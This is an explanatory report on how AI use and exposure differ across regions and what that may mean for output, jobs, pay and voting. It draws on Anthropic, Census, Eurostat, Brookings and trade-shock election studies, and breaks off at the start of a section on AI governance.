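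Some barriers to AI use are easier to remove than others. About a fifth of firms that don't plan to use AI told the Census Bureau that they knew too little about what it can do, and a similar share had safety concerns. But the most common reason they gave was that AI did not apply to their business. Training might persuade an accountant in rural Ohio to use AI more easily than a roofing company, which may have little use for AI yet.

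### Britain, the European Union and China

There is far less evidence on regions within other countries. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 9% of businesses used AI in September 2023 and 23% two years later. Professional, financial and information firms make up a much larger share of businesses in London than in the rest of the country. If British firms resemble American ones in the same industries, London should lead in AI use as well as development, though its lead in use should be smaller.

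Differences within the European Union are wider than those between American states. The share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the rate rose from 28% to 42% in Denmark between 2024 and 2025, and from 3% to 5% in Romania. Romania's rate grew slightly faster in proportion, but the gap between the two countries widened from about 25 to 37 percentage points.

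A larger share of people use AI in some EU countries than in the United States. *微软报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Microsoft's estimate that close to half of working-age people in France and Ireland used AI by the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33.0% in the United States. Use is high in France even though it has far fewer AI developers than the United States. These national estimates do not show whether people in rural Auvergne use AI as much as people in Paris.

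About 515 million people in China, or 37% of the population, used generative AI in mid-2025, according to the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. At the end of 2023, about a third of rural residents were not online, compared with a sixth of urban residents, so rural areas would have lagged well behind even if everyone with a connection had used AI.

### Equal use may not bring equal gains

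A count of conversations treats a recipe and a piece of software equally. In Anthropic's data from spring 2026, building an app takes more than three times as much computing as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as much. Tasks from well-paid occupations also tend to use more computing. Two states could therefore have the same AUI even if people in one used Claude for much more valuable work.

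New users have been bringing less valuable tasks. Anthropic found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. The average value of the tasks people bring to Claude, measured by the hourly wage of the workers who normally do them, fell from $49.30 to $47.90. If most of the new users are in states that started using AI late, those states are catching up faster in the number of conversations than in the value of the work.

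Experience could also favour places that started using AI early. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a conversation success rate about five percentage points higher than that of newer users. Some of that difference came from the tasks they chose. The gap shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about four points after it also adjusted for country, AI model and type of use.

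Anthropic interprets this as possible evidence that people learn by using AI, but the comparison has two weaknesses. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude within six months, which would leave only the more successful ones in the experienced group. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so experienced users may have scored higher partly because they are better at getting answers that look complete.

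Even if experienced users' four-point advantage in success rate comes entirely from learning, it would create only a small gap between regions. If 70% of users in one region were experienced and 30% in another, the first region's success rate would be 1.6 percentage points higher. The gap could grow if experienced users also find uses for AI that beginners miss. They are already seven percentage points more likely than newer users to use Claude for work, which probably helps their local economy more than their higher success rate does.

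## Effects on regional output, productivity and jobs so far

Heavy use of AI in a region does not prove that AI has raised its output or income. Data on output, pay and jobs could show such gains, but they are published late and also reflect everything else that happened in the region. Most maps of AI's regional effects are therefore closer to forecasts, combining judgments about what AI could do with records of who works where.

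### How researchers score a region's exposure

Researchers score an occupation's AI exposure by judging whether AI could do or speed up each of its tasks and averaging the results. They then score a region by averaging its occupations' scores, weighted by local employment.

Suppose AI could halve the time needed for six of an accounts clerk's ten tasks, three of a nurse's ten and one of an electrician's ten. The table applies these shares to two invented metros.

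| Occupation | Score | Share of jobs in metro A | Share of jobs in metro B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerks | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Nurses | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Electricians | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| **Metro's exposure** | | **41%** | **26%** |

Metro A's exposure is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 41%. The difference between the metros comes entirely from their mix of jobs, because the method assumes that a clerk does the same work in both.

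Workers with a high exposure score may gain or lose from AI. For example, if AI lets each clerk with a score of 60% process twice as many invoices, the employer might take on more clients and pay the clerks more, or it might keep only half of them.

### Where exposure is highest

Large cities with many office jobs are among the most exposed to generative AI. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* applied exposure ratings for 738 occupations to local employment. In San Jose, 43% of workers could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. San Francisco, New York, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, also have high exposure, while Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, have little.

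Factory robots and earlier office software replaced routine work, much of it in small towns and in the industrial Midwest and the South. AEI notes that Brookings expected this pattern to continue in a 2019 study, which used data from 1980 to 2016 to project automation through 2030. Generative AI reversed the pattern within a few years, and capable robots could change it again.

Brookings estimates average exposure to AI at 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere, a modest gap. Actual use differs much more. Microsoft estimates that use in the most rural counties is half that in metropolitan counties. Rural residents apparently use AI less than their jobs would allow, though the two measures cover different groups of people.

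The OECD has mapped exposure to AI in the regions of 35 countries. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, warned that AI could widen the digital divide between urban and rural areas (OECD, 2024). But AI could also raise employment, productivity and incomes in rural regions, provided they have fast internet and suitable training, according to the OECD's *Job Creation and Local Economic Development*.

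A different method makes exposure look more evenly spread. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 occupations, then calculated the share of the country's wages paid for skills that these tools can perform. Such skills in technology jobs account for 2.2% of all wages. The wider index, which covers administrative, financial and professional work, is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion a year.

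Tennessee scores only 1.3% on the technology measure but 11.6% on the wider one, because its factories and warehouses also employ accountants, schedulers and clerks. South Dakota and Utah score higher than California. Virginia and Iowa have similar levels of exposure, but Virginia's comes mainly from finance and technology while Iowa's is spread over many industries, so a shock to one industry would affect Virginia more.

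Little evidence supports the wider index. Chopra and colleagues sorted states into three groups by exposure and again by Claude use, and found that 69% of states fell into the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. But this test used only the technology measure, so it does not confirm the scores for office work in Tennessee. The paper also gives Ohio's score as 11.8% in one place and 11.34% in another. That difference is larger than the one between Ohio and Tennessee, so rankings of states with similar scores are unreliable.

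Researchers can also infer what AI can do from patents. *AI and the economic divide* (2025) used a language model to compare 24,758 American AI patents, filed between 2015 and 2022, with descriptions of 17,879 work tasks. The metros most exposed to AI were centres of creative industries and places that depend on a few industries. A specialised metro has fewer other employers to hire workers if its main industry cuts staff. But most of these patents predate the generative AI boom, and companies never use many of the inventions they patent.

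### Output in 2024 and 2025

Output data do not clearly show large metros growing faster than other areas. Real GDP rose in 2,131 counties and fell in 947 in 2025, according to figures the Bureau of Economic Analysis published on 2 December 2026. In 2024, it rose in 2,273 counties and fell in 809, according to the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product by County and Personal Income by County, 2024* (2026).

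National GDP grew by 2.3% in 2025, but the median county grew by 1.5%, according to *Real GDP by county* (2026) on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Counties with large economies therefore tended to grow faster than the typical county. Yet growth averaged 4.5% in the least populous tenth of counties, compared with 2.1% in the most populous tenth.

The second average is a poor guide to ordinary rural places, because one project can greatly change a tiny county's GDP, as the wind farm did in Foard County. Esmeralda County, Nevada, which has fewer than 1,000 residents, grew by 127.2%. Esmeralda alone added 0.4 percentage points to the average for the group's roughly 311 counties.

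Comparing metropolitan areas has also become harder because the Bureau stopped publishing their GDP and income figures in February 2026. Researchers now have to assemble these figures from county data.

Santa Clara County, which makes up most of the San Jose metro, is the best place outside San Francisco to look for gains from developing AI. Google and the chip designer Nvidia have their headquarters there. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) shows that the county's output rose from $437.0 billion in 2024 to $476.7 billion in 2025. The growth rates below come from the same series and are not adjusted for inflation.

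| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | 7.5% |
| 2022–2025 | 7.5% |
| 2023 alone | 5.0% |
| 2024 alone | 8.4% |
| 2025 alone | 9.1% |

The acceleration since 2023 is consistent with an AI boom, and the county's growth in 2025 was well above the national rate of roughly 5% before inflation. But the county grew just as fast in the 2010s, when inflation was lower. AI may be extending Silicon Valley's lead, but these figures do not yet show a break with the past. Private service industries accounted for almost all of the county's growth in 2024, expanding by $33.8 billion, according to FRED.

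Real GDP in King County, which includes Seattle, grew by 5.8% in 2024, compared with 2.8% nationally. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *County Gross Domestic Product and Personal Income, 2024* (2026) attributes 2.59 percentage points of that growth to the information industry, which includes software, and 2.37 points to retail. Without the information industry's contribution, the county would still have grown by 3.2%. Some of the 2.59 points came from AI, but the industry's output also includes Microsoft's games and office software. Any gains from using AI in local hospitals or banks would appear under other industries.

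### More output without many more jobs

In *AI is driving divergent growth trends across US metros*, the consultancy Oxford Economics attributes a split between American metros to AI. New York, San Francisco and Seattle lead in GDP growth, but their job growth has not kept up. Smaller university cities such as Madison, Wisconsin, and Boulder, Colorado, are also doing well. Six metros produce more than half of the country's output of technology services.

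A metro's output per worker can rise without anyone becoming more productive, because the mix of jobs can change. Suppose a metro has 50 jobs that each produce $300,000 a year and 50 that each produce $100,000. If five of the higher-output jobs replace five of the lower-output ones, output per worker rises by 5%, though each kind of job produces the same amount as before. Growing technology firms and shrinking shops would have this effect even if nobody used AI.

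Oxford Economics says that immigration and population change currently affect metro job markets more than AI does. When fewer immigrants arrive, a metro can add fewer workers, no matter how fast its output grows.

By the start of 2026, most studies of the national economy had also found limited evidence that AI raised productivity, according to Daly (2026) in *The AI Moment*. Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the example of lenders that use AI to check loan applications. They save time on individual steps but have not redesigned the whole process, much as early factories replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else.

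A regional gain could go unnoticed for two reasons. A 5% rise in productivity in a metro that produces 2% of national output would add only 0.1% to the national figure, which is too small to notice. Official figures can also fail to show a turning point until they are revised. Daly notes that data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, but later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995.

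### How much of the growth is investment

Company spending on AI can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. National GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and the Bureau lists investment first among the contributors, ahead of consumer spending. Investment includes data centres and their equipment, but also ordinary factories, homes and machinery.

No official figure shows how much of a county's growth comes from investment, because the Bureau divides county GDP by the industry that produces it, not by type of spending. The construction industry's share gives some indication, but it does not separate data centres from houses.

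An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A company spends $1 billion on a data centre in a county whose GDP is $5 billion. Of that, $700 million pays for equipment and $100 million for materials, all from outside the county. The remaining $200 million pays local builders and raises the county's GDP by 4%. If no similar project follows, the county loses that $200 million the next year. GDP can rise and fall in this way without any change in the builders' productivity.

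National accounts also treat AI developers' research and software as investment. When a developer makes these for its own use, statisticians generally value them at what they cost to make, so hiring more researchers can raise local GDP long before a customer buys the result. Growth in data-centre counties and the Bay Area may therefore reflect expected gains from AI as much as gains that have already occurred.

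### Jobs in exposed occupations

Most studies of AI and employment compare occupations across a whole country. They can show what might happen in exposed regions, but they do not measure regional effects, and their results conflict.

The best-known American result comes from a study of payroll records by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review, reports that after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. But Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. Both results could be right, since young people make up a small part of total employment.

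*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the same household survey, with an AI exposure score that changes as AI advances from chatbots to agents. It compares occupations that have similar workers but whose exposure rose by different amounts. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time and concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason employment fell among young workers.

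| Evidence | Result | Main threat to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| American payroll records | 16% relative fall at ages 22–25 | Something else may have hurt the same occupations |
| Chandar's survey comparison | No systematic difference | Changes among young workers may be hard to see in the total |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | 1.9% fall in total employment, not distinguishable from zero | Exposure is not the same as use |
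| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | AI not the main cause of the fall among the young | Danish employers may respond differently from others |

The 1.9% estimate is too imprecise to support firm conclusions, since its margin of error runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 1%. The study also found that young people's employment held up in health care and other in-person services. Some of the gap between work that is exposed to AI and work that isn't therefore comes from hospitals hiring more, which AI did not cause.

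Studies that compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also have a timing problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the decline in these jobs began before the release. Two other plausible causes of San Francisco's job losses, high interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic, also predate ChatGPT. Such pressures fall most heavily on metros with many software jobs, which are also the most exposed to AI.

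Even the largest of these estimated effects would barely be visible in regional statistics. Suppose that young workers in the most exposed occupations hold 3% of the jobs in one metro and 2% in another. A 16% fall in their employment would eliminate 0.48% of jobs in the first metro and 0.32% in the second. That difference of 0.16 percentage points is smaller than the normal year-to-year variation between metros. The harm to these young workers could still be serious, and it could grow if employers stop training beginners who would have become senior staff.

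### Falling pay in central Beijing

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* comes closer to measuring a local effect, because it compares 1,383 neighbourhoods in one city. The researchers had five AI models rate 1,605 occupations and used job advertisements to calculate each neighbourhood's exposure in 2018. They then compared changes in advertised pay before and after ChatGPT's release. Later changes in hiring could not affect the exposure measure, because it dates from four years before the release.

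Pay fell by about 13% in neighbourhoods whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. The drop was about 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods at random 500 times, and only two of the shuffles gave a more extreme result.

The most exposed neighbourhoods, such as the technology district of Zhongguancun, kept attracting highly educated workers while pay fell. The researchers call this a "high-skill trap". They suggest that AI made skilled tasks easier for others to do, and that too many graduates then competed for the tasks that remained. Their before-and-after tests of these two explanations gave no statistically clear result for either.

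The paper describes a growing AI divide because exposure stayed concentrated in the centre of Beijing. But pay in exposed neighbourhoods, which had been higher to begin with, fell, narrowing the gap with the rest of the city.

Other events that hit the same neighbourhoods are the main threat to the study's findings. China tightened its regulation of technology companies from 2021, the pandemic disrupted business until 2023, and the property market slumped. When the researchers adjusted for each neighbourhood's dependence on the affected industries, the estimated fall in pay hardly changed, at 14%. But pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A second method, based on each neighbourhood's mix of industries, failed a validity check because the neighbourhoods were already following different trends.

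ChatGPT's release is also an odd starting date for China, where OpenAI doesn't offer the service and Chinese companies opened comparable chatbots to the general public only in August 2023. If AI caused the fall in pay, the effect should have grown in 2024 as more people used AI, but it shrank. The data also cover advertised pay, not the pay of existing staff. The study is a reason to take falling pay in rich office districts seriously, but it is weak evidence that AI has already caused it.

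### Will AI widen or narrow the gaps?

In *AI will deepen regional inequality* (April 2026), Oxford Economics predicted that large cities with strong professional services would gain most from AI because they have skilled workers who can use it. Industrial and rural regions often lack both the skills and the exposure to AI. Oxford Economics expects job losses to stay within particular professions, and smaller cities to have to compete harder for skilled workers and innovative firms.

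Capital Economics, a rival consultancy, expects office employment to stay flat through 2026 as technology companies cut back and AI does some of the work (*A mid-year stock-take on US sector and metro level job growth*). It expects Southern metros to keep growing faster than most others. This is compatible with the previous forecast, since New York could lead in output per worker while Southern metros add more jobs.

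One argument for the opposite view, that AI will narrow regional gaps, is that it helps less experienced workers most. In a customer-support study that Goff cites, novices' productivity rose by 34% while experts' hardly changed. If novices made up half of the office workers in one metro and a fifth in another, and all workers started with similar output, these gains would raise office productivity by 17% in the first metro and 7% in the second. Poorer regions would catch up this way only if their workers resemble those novices and their employers adopt AI as quickly as those in richer regions.

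AI could automate well-paid office work, which would hurt rich metros most. Frey compares this danger with the decline of manufacturing towns.

Which side is right depends largely on how much more office work customers buy when it becomes cheaper. Suppose that consultants write 1,000 reports a year, each taking 10 hours, and AI cuts the time to eight hours. Customers would have to order 25% more reports, or 1,250, to keep the consultants' total hours at 10,000. If lower prices lead them to order 1,375, total hours rise by 10%, to 11,000, but if they order only 1,125, hours fall by 10%, to 9,000.

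The next table shows these two outcomes for a rich metro and a poorer one with the same number of workers, assuming that hourly pay stays the same and workers do not replace lost hours with other work. Average income is $90,000 in the rich metro, half of it from skilled office work, and $60,000 in the poorer one, a quarter of it from skilled office work.

| Invented case | Rich metro | Poorer metro | Gap |
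|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Demand for office work rises by 10% | $94,500 | $61,500 | $33,000 |
| Demand for office work falls by 10% | $85,500 | $58,500 | $27,000 |
| Demand falls by 10%, and the rich metro's shareholders receive half of the savings | $88,500 | $58,500 | $30,000 |

When demand rises, both metros gain and the gap between them widens. A fall in demand narrows the gap only because the rich metro loses more, so regional equality could improve while every region becomes poorer.

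The last row adds shareholders' gains. For each pair of workers, one in each metro, employers save a total of $6,000. If half of that goes to shareholders in the rich metro, the gap returns to $30,000. If more than half does, the gap exceeds $30,000, even though the metro's office workers have lost pay.

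## How regional decline has changed votes before AI

Forecasts that AI will disrupt politics by widening regional gaps rely mostly on evidence from earlier shocks. Chinese imports, industrial robots and welfare cuts each hit some places much harder than others, and researchers have compared how the harder-hit places and the rest voted afterwards.

### From a closed factory to a changed vote

The usual explanation starts with what a place produces. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) reports that China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. That increase mattered far more to a town that made furniture than to one that depended on its hospital.

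Unemployment then rose in the exposed parts of the United States, more people claimed government benefits, and house prices and tax revenue fell. Local governments had less money when more residents needed help, and Autor and colleagues suggest that this made groups of voters compete harder for what was left.

Some people could move away, but an earlier study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the population of exposed areas hardly changed. A laid-off worker whose house has lost value may be unable to afford a city with more jobs, as Ganong and Shoag's comparison of janitors suggests. Those who stay may have to take worse jobs. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) describes how factories elsewhere ruined Northamptonshire's cloth trade during the Industrial Revolution, and former weavers crowded into farm work for decades, at much lower pay than weaving had once offered.

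Voters may respond to regional decline by turning against whoever is in office. They may also demand compensation for the economic shock or protection from it. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, argue that many western Europeans gave up on compensation because they stopped believing governments' promises of it. After the Second World War, governments had combined free trade with generous welfare, but that welfare became harder to pay for as companies became freer to move to low-tax countries. Radical-right parties, such as France's National Front, offered trade barriers and national pride instead.

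### How researchers isolate the cause

Most of these studies use the mix of jobs in each area before a shock to estimate how hard the shock hit that area. Suppose Chinese imports rise by 20% of national sales in furniture and by 1% in food processing. A county with 10% of its jobs in furniture and 5% in food processing has an exposure of 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 1, or 2.05 percentage points. A county with 1% in furniture and 14% in food processing has an exposure of 0.34 points, although both have the same share of factory jobs.

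Imports can also rise because of demand at home. If Americans buy more furniture, imports and American furniture jobs may grow together, which hides the harm from Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues therefore use an instrument, as Anthropic did to remove sampling error from its state figures. They predict each area's exposure from Chinese sales of the same goods in eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If Chinese furniture sells much better there too, the likely cause is cheaper production in China rather than rising American demand. Studies of European votes use Chinese exports to the United States in the same way, and some studies of robots use the number of robots in other countries.

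Even with an instrument of this kind, furniture counties may differ from food-processing counties in education, religion or long-running political trends. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, and the size of the estimated effect often depends on which ones they include.

### Chinese imports and American elections

Autor and colleagues found a small effect on presidential elections. Here and below, a "more exposed" place has higher exposure than three-quarters of all places, and a "less exposed" one has higher exposure than only a quarter. Between 2000 and 2016, the two-party vote in more exposed counties shifted about 1 percentage point towards the Republicans relative to less exposed ones. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It was more than twice as large before the researchers allowed each of nine parts of the country to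 follow its own trend.

Trade changed who sat in Congress much more than it changed the total vote. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose about 15 percentage points more in areas more exposed to trade than in less exposed ones, and about half of that difference came from a lower chance of electing a moderate Democrat. Yet the Republican share of the congressional vote hardly changed, and in some years it fell. Republicans gained votes in close districts, where a few thousand can decide the seat, while Democrats gained votes in uncompetitive districts.

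The same shock also made exposed counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans, though these estimates are imprecise, and made other exposed counties more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Campaign donations in exposed areas grew on the left and the right but not in the centre.

Another team, led by the economist Yi Che, found that import competition hurt Republican presidential candidates in elections between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues reply that Che's team studied earlier years and that its only estimate for presidential elections is hard to interpret. The disagreement is a reason to put more trust in the finding that trade shocks move votes than in any claim about which party gains.

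### Imports, Brexit and the radical right

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, compared regional results with the growth of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. The Leave vote was about 2 percentage points higher where this import shock was one standard deviation larger. Leave won 49% in Merseyside and 57% in Herefordshire, Worcestershire and Warwickshire. In Good Authority's *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?*, they attributed at least three of those eight points to imports.

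These are averages, and individual cities can differ. VoxEU's *Globalisation and Brexit* reports that Leicester, a city with a long history of making clothes, had the largest import shock of any British region, more than 12 times that of central London. Leicester still voted narrowly to remain.

*Not so far east*, by an independent team, repeated the study and confirmed the result. It also found an apparently larger effect from central and eastern European imports, which suggests that voters distinguish to some extent between sources of competition.

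Colantone and Stanig's wider study covers 76 elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Radical-right parties, which averaged 5% of the vote, received about 0.7 percentage points more in regions more exposed to the import shock than in less exposed ones. Exposed regions were not always poor. Voters in Lombardy, one of Italy's richest regions, chose more strongly nationalist parties than voters in Calabria, one of its poorest, and the import shock accounts for about a quarter of the difference.

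### Robots and the 2016 presidential election

Frey and colleagues applied the same approach to industrial robots. They used the mix of industries in each American local labour market to estimate how many robots per thousand workers companies had added between 2011 and 2015. The increase was 0.99 in more exposed counties and 0.33 in less exposed ones. By their preferred estimate, that difference added about 0.9 percentage points to the change between Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 and Donald Trump's in 2016. The average county moved 5.9 points towards the Republicans.

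They also calculated that if robot exposure had grown 95% less, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the election. But in this scenario Clinton wins Pennsylvania by 0.01% of the vote, roughly 600 votes, and she loses the election without that state. A tiny error in the estimate would therefore reverse the conclusion.

A larger weakness is that the preferred estimate cannot separate the effect of robots from anything else that may have happened to the same industries in the same four years. Its instrument combines each area's industries in 1980 with the growth of robots in American industries. A second instrument, based on robots in ten European countries, deals better with this problem but becomes too weak to be useful once the researchers make all their adjustments.

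### When governments withdraw support

Colantone and Stanig measured growth in Chinese imports up to 2007, nine years before the Brexit vote. Welfare cuts may help explain the delay. From 2010 the British government reduced benefits by about £900 a year per working-age adult in Blackpool, a declining seaside resort, and by less than £200 in the City of London.

Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, combined the results of all British elections since 2000 with surveys that followed the same people over time. In districts with average austerity cuts, support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, rose by roughly 4 to 12 percentage points more than in districts with few cuts, depending on the election. People who lost benefits also became more likely to support the party. Because a shift of 2 points would have reversed the referendum result, Fetzer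 concludes that Remain could have won without the cuts.

Unlike the import studies, his comparison of districts does not rely on an outside event that determined where the cuts fell. The cuts were deepest where many people already claimed benefits, and those places might have turned to UKIP anyway. The surveys make this less likely because they compare the same person's views before and after a cut.

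In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit*, a summary on his website, Fetzer argues that free trade and the welfare state depend on each other. Voters in a region that loses its industry may accept free trade as long as benefits and training soften the loss. If so, the political effect of an economic shock depends partly on how the government responds.

### Places that feel they do not matter

The geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose gave this pattern its best-known name in *The revenge of the places that don't matter* (2018). He argues that economists and governments saw large cities as the main source of growth and offered people elsewhere little except advice to move. Many could not move because they were too old, lacked the skills or could not afford a home in a booming city, and others did not want to leave. Those who stayed used their votes to retaliate against a system that seemed to have abandoned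 them.

In his account, long decline matters more than poverty. Many of the places that revolted had once been prosperous, and some of their better-off residents joined in. He proposes developing the economic strengths of each place, since welfare payments alone would leave residents feeling just as unwanted.

His 2018 evidence is mainly maps and examples from several countries, which cannot show what caused the votes. A later study with Lewis Dijkstra and Hugo Poelman covered more than 63,000 electoral districts in the EU and found that parties hostile to the EU did better in places with long-term economic and industrial decline. This supports his description, but it is still a correlation.

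### Their own loss or their region's?

Colantone and Stanig found that a trade shock changes the votes of more people than those who lose money from it. In the Brexit data, service workers in regions exposed to Chinese imports reacted much as factory workers did, although Chinese goods could not replace them directly. Retired people were the main exception. The political scientists Hays, Lim and Spoon describe the same pattern in earlier research on trade. Exposed regions move towards right-wing populism, but the individuals whom trade harms are no more likely to do so than others.

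Robots seem to affect votes differently. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast companies in the person's country were installing robots. Using people's current jobs would have been misleading, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi would count as a taxi driver.

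People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* puts the effect at 2.8 percentage points, against a baseline of 4.8%. In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and his co-authors also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

Some of the distress that Anelli and colleagues found among individuals does not show up in regional figures, because robots help some workers and harm others in the same place. Suppose robots replace 50 of a region's 1,000 workers and raise the pay of 50 others. If the workers who lost their jobs move towards the radical right and the same number of better-paid workers move away from it, the region's total radical-right vote does not change.

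Imports and robots may therefore require different measures. Import competition can close most of a town's main industry, so nearly everyone is affected. Companies that buy robots are often growing, which can keep the local economy healthy even as some of their workers lose out. If AI resembles robots in this respect, a metro with rising output could still have many angry voters.

### The ordinary winners of digital technology

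Most research on technology and voting focuses on people who lost out from technological change, but Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll studied the whole British workforce in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022). They followed individual workers between 1997 and 2017 and measured how much computing and communications equipment and software each industry used.

As an industry became more digital, its workers with middle or high levels of education tended to earn more. They also became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the party in government. Gallego and her co-authors call these ordinary winners a stabilising force. These workers have no reason to protest, so accounts of a revolt against technology rarely mention them.

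Counting only the losers would therefore exaggerate the political effect of a new technology. But the winners' votes offset the losers' votes more in national politics than in any particular declining town. If the winners live mainly in successful cities and the losers elsewhere, mainstream parties can keep their national support while the regions grow further apart.

### How much of the vote do economic shocks explain?

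Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019) that many researchers confuse whether an economic shock could have changed the result of a close election with how much of a populist candidate's support the shock explains. He accepts that shocks can decide elections but thinks they account for only a modest part of populist support.

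Autor and colleagues calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much, and Frey and colleagues reached the same result for robots. The estimated effects are small relative to the total vote, but either could have been decisive because Trump won the three states by a combined 77,744 votes.

| Shock | Effect on the vote | Overall vote |
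|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, United States | 1.0 point for Republicans | 49% for Trump, two-party share |
| Robots, United States | 0.9 points for Trump | 49%, two-party share |
| Chinese imports, Britain | 2 points for Leave | 51.9% |
| Chinese imports, western Europe | 0.7 points for the radical right | 5% on average |

The first, second and fourth rows compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, and the third shows the effect of one standard deviation. Only the western European effect is large relative to the overall vote, at about a seventh of the total.

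Comparisons between regions can also understate how much the economy changed votes. If factory closures in Ohio made voters everywhere more hostile to trade, comparing Ohio with Colorado would leave out the change that both states shared. The combined effect of imports, robots and welfare cuts may also be larger than the estimate for any one of them, but they often affected the same towns, so adding the estimates would count some votes twice.

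Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart offer a cultural explanation instead. They argue that older and less educated voters are reacting against decades of social change, including more ethnic diversity and less traditional views of family and religion. The Brexit surveys give this view some support. Attitudes to immigration strongly predicted the Leave vote, and the import shock predicted very little once Colantone and Stanig accounted for those attitudes.

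But an economic shock can change votes by changing attitudes. If a factory closure makes people hostile to immigration, and that hostility makes them vote Leave, then comparing only people who are equally hostile leaves out much of the closure's effect. Colantone and Stanig found that people in regions with larger import shocks had more negative views of immigration, while the amount of immigration had no clear relation to those views. The published version, *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), does find, however, that the Leave vote was higher where more immigrants had come from countries that had recently joined the EU.

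Colantone and Stanig looked for effects of import shocks on cultural attitudes in 15 countries in *The Economic Determinants of the "Cultural Backlash"* (2018). Their 2019 review, *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*, treats economic and cultural explanations as partly competing and partly complementary. That seems right for Brexit, where economic decline probably made some voters more receptive to a campaign about immigration. Economic decline does not explain the many Leave voters in prosperous areas.

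### Why the blame rarely fell on machines

Voters harmed by robots mostly turned to parties that campaigned against immigration and trade, although limiting either would not remove robots from factories. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. But neither main presidential candidate in 2016 made such limits central to the campaign, and both blamed China for economic problems.

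The Luddites, English textile workers most of whom could not vote, smashed textile machinery between 1811 and 1813. Modern voters can choose only among the policies that parties offer, and voters who suffer the same loss can choose different ones. In the American import study, areas exposed to import competition moved right if they had a white majority and left otherwise.

James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that members of Congress from districts exposed to import competition became more likely to vote for trade barriers. The effect was equally strong in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as strong in competitive ones. A regional shock can therefore change national policy without changing which party holds the seat.

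Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions is one reason the reaction to automation moved voters to the right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Strong unions might have turned the same anger into demands for higher pay or better benefits. He and his colleagues were still collecting data to test this.

Colantone sees one advantage of robots over imports. He told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots are successful, so in principle they make money that could compensate the losers and help rebuild regional economies. Whether that money reaches a declining region depends on taxes and public spending.

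## How regional interests shape support for AI governance

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates were offering voters many AI policies. AI governance means the laws and public rules on developing, using and taxing AI and housing its data centres. Regions have different stakes in each part. Safety rules bind the few companies that build the most capable models. Limits on data centres mostly affect the places that could host them, and taxes determine who shares in the profits. Pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides state or local rules, determines whether a region can act on its own interests.

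### What self-interest predicts

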